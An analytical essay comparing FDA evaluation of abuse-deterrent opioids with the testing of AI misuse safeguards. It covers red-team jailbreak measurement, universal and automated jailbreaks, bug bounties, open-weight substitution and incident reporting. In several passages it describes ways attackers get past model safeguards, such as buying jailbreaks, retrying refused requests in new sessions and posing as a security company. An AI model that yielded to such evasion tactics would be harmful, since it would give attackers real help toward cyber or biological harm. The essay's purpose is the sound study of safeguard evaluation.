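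*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to make the link. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the added harm below a threshold, which might be measured in deaths or dollars per year.

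Some of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Their procedure follows AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, five-step guidance from February 2025. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether this is enough. AISI wants third parties to collect or check some of the evidence, but the developer still makes the final decision, whereas the FDA makes the final decision on a drug label.

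### Measuring the effort to get past safeguards

The hypothetical developer trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests, verifies users' identities, and bans suspicious accounts. Classifiers (separate models that screen text) check every request and answer. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting help that the safeguards should block, and retrains its models against new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

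To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what someone working toward one kind of harm would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model would be without safeguards). Each red teamer's results are plotted as a curve showing how many requests the model has fulfilled after a given number of hours.

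The main test doesn't enforce bans because they would constantly interrupt the red teamers' work. Instead, red teamers are notified when the system would have banned them, and time is added to their total. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks to determine how much time to add.

The hours resemble the FDA's Category 1 evidence, since both measure how much effort an attack takes rather than whether it is possible. The scores from 0 to 1 are closer to Category 2, because they measure how much of the model's dangerous ability gets past the safeguards, much as a blood test measures how much of the opioid gets past a tablet's defenses.

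Clymer and colleagues pay more attention than the FDA does to whether testers want to succeed. Contractors earn a bonus for raising the estimate of risk, and members of the public earn money only if they succeed. Red teamers should not own shares in the developer, and the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. Red teamers can start with the easiest requests and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might. Shah and colleagues would go further and give the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or let it attack a weakened version of them, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the red team does.

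AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another leading model released six months later.

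The second attack took about 40 times as long, but this kind of test measures what attackers know at the time as well as how strong the safeguard is. The 10-minute attack used a method that was already public, while the expert had to develop a new one for the seven-hour attack. If someone had already posted that new method online, the expert might have broken the second model's safeguards in minutes too.

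### From effort to expected harm

The second part of the safety case is an uplift model, which turns the red team's hours into an estimate of harm. It covers attempts by novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. The integral averages that chance over attempts of every length, weighted by how common each length is.

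The developer calculates R with no assistant, with the assistant but no safeguards, and with both. Only p(t) changes. The uplift is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm with no assistant, and it has to stay below T. (The paper's printed formula for the harm with no assistant uses the success rate for the unprotected one, which is evidently a slip.)

Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the chance of success with no assistant. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. The red team's results then enter through the equation

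p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice who can make Q useful requests per day needs r/Q days to make r requests of an unprotected assistant. Safeguards add E(r) days, the evasion time that the red team measured. The novice makes the same progress but takes longer, so the safeguards reduce harm only because some people give up before they finish.

In an example with invented numbers, novices make ten attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. They spend two days evading the safeguards for every day of useful work, so 90 days with the safeguarded assistant yield as much useful work as 30 days with the unprotected one, and 180 days yield as much as 60.

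| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance of success, no safeguards | Chance of success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 180 days | 20% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected damage per year | – | $70 million | $480 million | $140 million |

The assistant adds $410 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $70 million with them. If T is $100 million, the developer can release the assistant with its safeguards. But if the experts had expected 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the assistant would add $140 million even with safeguards and would fail, although the red team's results were the same.

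Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but say a developer can choose cautious values. For many steps of the finished safety case, the only evidence they list is expert assessment. The model is still useful because the developer has to write down guesses that a general statement of low risk would hide. However, the final dollar figure deserves much less trust than the number of hours the red team spent.

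The result can be too optimistic because the model assumes that novices keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. If the safeguards in the example required 20 days of evasion for every day of work, someone who tried for 180 days would make less than nine days' progress. The equation would put their chance of success near zero, compared with 2 percent with no assistant. The assistant would therefore appear to prevent harm, when in practice the person would switch to working without it. A developer can fix this by using the no-assistant figure as the minimum chance of success.

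### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure part of the uplift directly by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

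The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials they needed. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

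Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

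Other results suggest AI gave some help. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They also warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, and models have improved considerably since mid-2025.

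AISI found a much larger effect on written plans. The odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used leading models as for people who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues' participants also had to carry out their plans, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some of the work was probably easier to learn by watching someone do it.

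The trial looks like a Category 3 drug trial, but it answers a different question. The internet group corresponds to the placebo, and the group with the largely unprotected models corresponds to the positive control, the conventional opioid. No group corresponds to the deterrent tablet. The trial measured how much the models help, which is like measuring how much people enjoy oxycodone. To test a safeguard, it would have needed a third group that used a protected model and the best jailbreak available. (The control was also imperfect, since switching off classifiers doesn't by itself remove a model's trained refusals.)

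Even with a third group, Hong and colleagues' study would have shown little about safeguards, because the positive control first has to beat the placebo. On the study's main outcome, people with AI did slightly worse than people without it, so there was no measurable help for a safeguard to remove.

A trial that could detect the difference would be large. Volunteers in a drug study can try every treatment on different days, but someone who has learned to grow cells can't unlearn it, so each person can join only one group. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 250 people in each of the three groups, or about 750 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. A trial that measured how many steps people complete would need fewer people, because far more of them make partial progress than finish.

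### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic has something close to a positive control for its own safeguards, because it released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated June 9, covers both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, they pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos scores far higher on skills such as exploit development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

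This comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards better than comparing two different models would. But people running ordinary cyber tests don't try to hide what they are doing from a classifier, so the result is more like the opioid blood level from an intact tablet than from a crushed one.

For the equivalent of crushing, Anthropic relied on bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, and on specialist testers. SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* summarized the results:

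| Test of Fable's safeguards | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on specific simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs, trying to create ransomware | 20 hours | Unsuccessful |
| Unnamed partner, single requests about cyberattacks | Not given | The model complied with none |

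These are good results, especially next to AISI's record of breaking every system it had tested by late 2025. The public bounty is less demanding than its size suggests, though. A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours works out at 36 seconds each, so many of them must have been quick or automated. A thousand hours spread over many people is also not the same as one expert working for months. And 10a Labs attacked Fable's safeguards on the weaker Opus 4.8, whereas the FDA wants companies to test the product they intend to sell. (The unnamed partner did test the final version of Fable.)

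OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance, someone who tried eight times would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may never work and repeated attempts can draw attention to the account. Unlike a curve of requests against hours, though, a refusal rate doesn't show how long the safeguards would hold against someone who keeps trying.

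Both companies also worry about attackers who aren't novices. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced groups significant help with chemical or biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues' safety case works only if helping novices is the only way the assistant can raise the risk, so a developer with Anthropic's concern would need a separate argument for well-resourced attackers.

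### Applying the drug rules

The FDA expects a company to compare its tablet with a named product, and with a similar deterrent tablet if one is already on sale. OpenAI named its comparator, but it was the company's own earlier model, which let 41 percent of requests through, so beating it isn't a high standard. AISI has compared safeguards across companies, which would be closer to what the FDA expects, but it didn't name the models in its published results, so customers and regulators can't tell whose safeguards are stronger.

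Drug companies also have to set the margin for success before a liking trial begins. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. These thresholds can determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not how strong the safeguards have to be. In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* still described choosing a measure and a threshold as a key challenge. Clymer and colleagues' T would meet the FDA's standard if a developer announced it before testing. Readers can't tell from a refusal rate of 91.5 percent alone what rate would have stopped the release.

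AI testing has a partial equivalent of the rule that the most effective attack goes forward into later tests. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which keeps old weaknesses from returning unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues use the red team's results in their estimate of harm, but they combine all the red teamers' curves, so the best attacker counts as one among many. The FDA would use the best attack, which seems the better choice for AI too, because other people can copy that attack. In a human trial, switching the safeguards off is a reasonable stand-in for the best attack, given how accurate AISI found jailbroken models' answers to be.

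Developers do better at separating kinds of misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results for cyber misuse specifically, and the Opana ER data showed how badly a combined figure can mislead. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, reports that breaking one AI model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories, so an average would misrepresent both. Even one category may be too broad, since AISI found models that answered some harmful requests directly while refusing others in the same category.

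The last rule is that a claim should go no further than the evidence. Anthropic made a suitably limited claim when it stated that it had "not yet seen" successful jailbreaks of its production system on complex, realistic cyber tasks. OpenAI's tests can also support its claim that Astra is more robust than its predecessor. But no outside body approves these statements the way the FDA approves drug labels.

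That matters most when someone disputes a claim. After Fable 5 was released, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. As Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a complaint about its own product, and the answer depended on what counts as a jailbreak. If a developer counts only answers that give meaningful help with real harm, it should publish that definition before testing starts.

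### Copying, automation and quick repairs

Copying a known method for defeating a tablet is easier than discovering it, but still takes tools, time and tablets. By contrast, a universal jailbreak, as Clymer and colleagues define it, can be applied to any request automatically by a program or with trivial effort by a person. In the invented example above, publishing one would raise the expected damage from $140 million a year toward $480 million, even though the safeguards would not have changed since passing the test.

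Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks, whereas people have to crush and inject tablets by hand. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of skilled work are therefore becoming a poor measure of the effort needed to attack an AI system, and developers should also report the number of requests and the computing cost. The number of requests is useful because a hosted service can count them and may ban the account before the attack succeeds. Developers can automate attacks too, as OpenAI did in testing Astra.

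The developer's main advantage is speed. Purdue took years to replace the original OxyContin, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user within days. An Anthropic risk report lists rapid response as a protection and has a section on fixing universal jailbreaks that have become public. Such a company can also vary the safeguards by user, which isn't possible with a tablet. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when an account looks high-risk.

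Such changes also outdate test results, even when the developer means to improve the safeguards. The changelog for Anthropic's June system card notes that an earlier version of the card described the initial version of one set of safeguards. A drug company that changed its tablet this often would struggle to say which version it had tested. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teaming to continue as long as the model is available, and the developer to correct any dangerous weakness within a month.

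Clymer and colleagues tested that one-month deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk didn't cross the threshold at once, because attempts to cause harm take a long time and most of the people making them still had work to do. With the simulation's example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, which would give a developer time to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model. The delay depends on how long the harm takes to carry out. If an attacker needed only a few days, a one-month response would come too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

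## Adaptation and substitution after an AI model is released

A drug company with an abuse-deterrent label must run Category 4 studies of abuse, overdose and death once its tablet is on sale, but AI developers have no equivalent requirement. The public learns about AI misuse mainly from what developers choose to publish and from agencies that deal with the victims. Some governments also require developers to report serious incidents, though most of those reports stay confidential.

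### Counting the people who get caught

Developers publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. These reports usually describe selected cases and give the number of accounts or groups the company has banned. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

A developer's count of the misuse networks it has found resembles police records, which the FDA accepts only as supporting evidence of opioid abuse. The count can rise because misuse has increased or because the developer has become better at finding it. It leaves out everyone who escaped notice, probably including the most skilled attackers. Two developers may also define a network differently, so their totals can't show whose model is misused more.

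Outsiders can check very little about adaptation and substitution after a model is released, because the developer holds the conversations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The report left out the technical traces that other security companies use to confirm an attack, so readers mostly had to trust Anthropic.

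Sorting the cases by seriousness is also becoming harder. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a complete attack, from the first break-in to the theft of data, used to require skills that most would-be attackers lacked. AI is weakening that barrier, so the number of tools and techniques an attacker uses is no longer a reliable sign of how dangerous they are. A developer that ranks banned accounts by apparent sophistication could therefore put some of the most dangerous ones near the bottom.

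In one respect, AI developers have much better data than drug companies. Purdue never knew who had crushed a tablet, but a company that hosts a model can record every request and knows how many people use it. An independent body could draw random samples of conversations from several companies and judge them all by one definition of misuse, but none does. Privacy is an obstacle, though estimating how common the ordinary kinds of misuse are would require reading only a sample of conversations.

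### What the law requires developers to report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what the law calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading American developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines ranging from two days for infrastructure disruption to 15 days for some other harms.

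California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days.

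California's law sets a very high threshold for misuse, covering incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a hospital that a person directed step by step could fall outside the law.

These rules produce evidence more like the case reports that revealed the clotting illness among people who injected Opana ER than like a Category 4 study. A few reports can reveal a new danger, but they can't show whether a safeguard reduced misuse, because nobody has to report how much misuse there was beforehand or how many people use the model. Developers may not hear about the harm either. The victim of a cyberattack sees the damage but usually doesn't know which model the attacker used. A company that releases open weights knows even less,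 because it receives no record of how people use their copies.

### Why population studies would miss the worst misuse

The best evidence on OxyContin came from 66,897 treatment assessments. If researchers questioned the same number of AI users, and one user in a million was trying to build a biological weapon, they would expect to find 0.07 such people. If they found none, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 user in 22,000 was trying to build one. For a model with 100 million users, that could still mean up to about 4,500 people.

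The people researchers most need to find also have the strongest reasons to lie. A criminal gains nothing by filling in a questionnaire about hacking, whereas someone entering drug treatment wants help, and the clinic needs to know what they took.

Researchers could instead ask the victims. CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks* describes a poll of 500 IT decision-makers in British organizations. A quarter reported experiencing an AI-driven attack, up from 12 percent in 2025. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, but it may partly reflect respondents' beliefs about whether AI was involved. Opioid users often misidentified pills they had held, and victims of a cyberattack have much less evidence about what was used against them. The poll also came from Databarracks, which sells backup and recovery services.

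Even a national agency can take time to detect a rise in AI-assisted attacks. On November 3, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements don't measure exactly the same thing, but the increase had apparently been under way for weeks before officials announced it.

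### Open models and resold access

The NCSC's November statement is the clearest official evidence of where attackers get their AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found that attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission.

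A person who runs an open model privately faces no filters or bans from the developer. A person who buys resold access still faces the hosted model's refusals and filters, but any identity check or ban applies to someone else's account, much as when a person buys a tablet prescribed to another patient.

Getting past an open model's refusals may take very little work. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that attackers were using older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards were easy to overcome. If a model refused, they could try again in a new session. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave only basic instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

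This evidence doesn't show that safeguards on the leading models drove attackers to open ones. Open models are also cheap, which would attract criminals even if hosted models refused nothing. With OxyContin, researchers could at least ask people in treatment what they had switched to and compare states with different histories. The NCSC's statement shows that attackers are using substitutes, but not how many switched to them or why.

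Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the view of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The automated tools worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

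### How far behind are the open models?

How much an attacker loses by switching to an open model depends on how good the open models are. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days back to when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index of AI ability.

| Open-weight model | Lag on the day its weights came out |
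|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew each day after that because no better open model appeared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and got 4.4 months.

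In cybersecurity the lag appears to be longer. Barry estimated it for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Closed models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, and the best had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate also came before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the lag may be shorter now.

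A lag in months doesn't directly show how much less an attacker can do. Mozilla's figures allow a rough conversion for general ability. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every d months, a lag of L months means that they can handle tasks

2^(L ÷ d)

times as long as open models can. With a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the ratio is 1.74. If closed models doubled every four months instead, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.1. A safeguard on the leading model therefore withholds more when AI is improving quickly, even if the lag stays the same.

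### What a safeguard on one model buys

Among people who left OxyContin, harm fell only if the share who switched to a substitute was smaller than h0 ÷ h1, where h0 is the old product's yearly harm and h1 is the substitute's. Heroin was more dangerous than OxyContin, but the substitute for an AI model is usually a weaker model. If h1 is smaller than h0, harm falls even if everyone switches, though it may not fall by much.

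Suppose a safeguard blocks a group of attackers completely. A share s of them move to an open model, and the rest give up. The share of the harm that the safeguard removes is

1 − s × h1 ÷ h0

The table uses invented values.

| Harm with the open model, compared with the leading one | Harm removed if all switch | Harm removed if half switch |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 52.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 65% |
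| 40% | 60% | 80% |

When an unprotected model is nearly as good as the safeguarded one, almost all of the safeguard's benefit comes from people who give up instead of switching. The safeguard also helps against those who switch if unprotected models lag far behind. A developer that reports how well its model resists jailbreaks should therefore also report how much an attacker could do with the best open model available that day. Jailbreak resistance might stay the same for a year while the safeguard's benefit to the public shrinks as open models improve.

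A safeguard can still backfire if the substitute is harder to monitor. Suppose a hosted model that answered freely would give an attacker a 10 percent chance of success, but the developer's monitoring would stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, leaving a 5 percent chance. If an unmonitored open model gives the attacker an 8 percent chance, h0 ÷ h1 is 0.625, and refusing does more harm than good if more than 62.5 percent of attackers switch to the open model. This does not justify answering questions about weapons that could kill thousands of people, but for lesser crimes a developer might prevent more harm by investigating a suspicious account before alerting the user.

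The lag also gives defenders time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model so they can find and fix security flaws before attackers have a similar model. But the fixes have to reach users quickly. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Months of warning are probably worth less against biological weapons, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be patched like software flaws.

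In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the lag matters as much as many people feared. Lambert had argued earlier that a leak of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 would have accelerated existing risks rather than caused a sudden jump. The evidence was that GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered about as capable, had been public for more than a month without obvious disaster. By October 30, after a wave of serious software flaws had emerged, Lambert largely stood by this argument but was "nervous about it".

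The NCSC later described old attacks carried out faster and at lower cost, which fits Lambert's prediction fairly well. But this is an incomplete test of the prediction, because GLM-5.3 scores five points below the preview version of Mythos on Epoch AI's index. Criminals may also need more than a few months to learn what a new model can do.

### Removing the knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any protection has to be part of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising as training continued, and traced this to security material in two later stages (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

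Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. The uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

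This comparison is unusually good because Moonshot could build the same model with and without the protection, whereas researchers who studied OxyContin had to guess what would have happened without the new design. As Maier suggests, other developers could be asked for the same figures. Removing the material had a modest effect. The failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five.

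Substitution reduces the benefit of the cuts. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Without the cuts, Kimi would have raised the highest score among open models to 90.5 percent. For attackers who use whichever open model scores highest, the cuts therefore lowered the best available score by 4.8 percentage points, about half as much as they lowered Kimi's own score.

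Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The FDA similarly requires that a generic tablet be no easier to abuse than the brand-name product. But a brand-name tablet stays roughly the same, while the best closed models keep improving. A developer could therefore follow Moonshot's principle and still publish a more dangerous model every few months, as long as a closed model was already at least as capable.

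The comparison Maier describes also covers only the unaltered model, which is like testing an intact tablet. Retraining the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed would be like crushing the tablet, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try it. A proper test would measure how much data, money and skill it takes to get the score back to 90.5 percent. If it took only a few hundred dollars, the protection would be close to worthless.

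### What withdrawal can mean

The FDA could end the supply of reformulated Opana ER by asking one company to stop selling it, and the tablets already in circulation would run out as people used them. A hosted AI model is even easier to withdraw, because users never have a copy. *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, an article from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 entirely in June 2026 after the White House effectively barred the company from offering it outside the United States. The withdrawal seems to have been temporary, since Mozilla's September report compared Fable 5's current price with those of open models.

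Open weights don't run out, and if Moonshot deleted its official download page, people could still use and copy the weights they had already downloaded. Legitimate companies would probably obey a recall, but criminals would ignore it, so a recall might take the model away from defenders while attackers kept it.

Governments could still make the model less convenient to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, so it would need roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory even if each parameter took only half a byte. That is far more than an ordinary computer has, so many people will use the model through a hosting company. A government could order these companies to stop offering it or to check who is using it. This would be much less effective for small models, or against a group that can run its own servers.

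An old AI model becomes less useful for attacks as companies fix the flaws it can find, which may eventually have some of the effect of a recall. Loui's account suggests that this happens slowly, because attackers were still using older models successfully against organizations that hadn't updated their software.

Nobody can undo the release of weights, so a developer needs more evidence before releasing them than before releasing a hosted model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for more than a week before it published the weights. A longer hosted-only period could reveal some problems, but customers of the hosted service can't alter the weights, so it would reveal little about what people will do once they can.

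### The burden on legitimate users

Some patients need opioids they can crush, and AI safeguards can create a similar problem for security researchers, who need to find software flaws and prove that they are real. Their requests can look exactly like an attacker's. The group that Anthropic reported in November 2025 posed as a security company doing defensive tests.

A hard tablet makes little difference to most patients, because they swallow it whole. But an AI filter can affect far more legitimate users than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests about security are malicious, and a filter blocks 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 95 percent of the requests it blocks are legitimate, even though it misclassifies only about 2 percent of all requests.

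Removing material from training, unlike adding a filter, doesn't leave users to contest refusals, but it makes the model worse at security work for everyone. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Removing material that would help an attacker presumably makes Kimi less useful for those inspections.

For opioids, a doctor decides who needs a crushable product, and a pharmacist checks the prescription. AI developers can copy part of this by giving verified users a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Large companies can pass verification more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. A fair scheme would need a route for people without a well-known employer, just as a prescription for liquid morphine doesn't depend on where the patient works.

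If a hosted model refuses a request, researchers can also download an open model and do the same work on their own machines. A close substitute therefore reduces both the benefit of a safeguard and its burden on legitimate users. That burden is greatest when the protected model remains much better than any available alternative for a long time. The safeguard also does the most good during that period, so that is when developers should put the most effort into verified access.

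### Where the comparison with opioids may mislead

People who depend on opioids become ill when they stop taking them. If they can't crush a tablet, they need another drug within hours, and many will accept a more dangerous one. A chatbot's refusal doesn't cause withdrawal, so a bored teenager who asks how to break into a school's computers may lose interest when refused. Safeguards could therefore prevent much more harm than the OxyContin record suggests.

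The harms also differ in kind. Opioid abuse causes thousands of separate deaths a year, so researchers can count them and compare rates. With AI, the greatest fear is a single attack that kills a very large number of people. A safeguard that prevented such an attack would be worth having even if it failed to stop almost any number of small crimes, and no study of average misuse could show its value. If both points are right, developers who use the opioid record as a guide might abandon safeguards that work, or wait for statistics that will never be available.

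The argument about dependence is right about casual users, who may well be the majority. It is much weaker for criminals who make a living from hacking and for people working for a government, because they have lasting reasons to continue and can switch easily. An opioid user who moved to heroin had to find a dealer and risk arrest, whereas an attacker can download another model in an afternoon. The NCSC's statement shows that some attackers already use the alternatives.

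The rarity of catastrophes makes Category 4 studies nearly useless for the worst kinds of misuse, but it also makes substitution more important, because the risk then depends heavily on whether the few most capable attackers have an alternative. Suppose 20 people attempt a catastrophic attack. Fifteen of them each have a 1 percent chance of success, and the other five are more skilled and each have a 3 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 26 percent. If a safeguard makes the 15 less skilled people give up but the other five switch to an equally good model, the chance is still 14 percent, so removing three-quarters of the attackers reduces the risk by less than half.

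The opioid record also includes a rare disaster, the HIV outbreak in Scott County. State health workers discovered it by tracing individual infections, without needing to know the national rate of injection. This is a reason to investigate individual AI incidents quickly, including failed attacks, which California's high threshold would mostly exclude.
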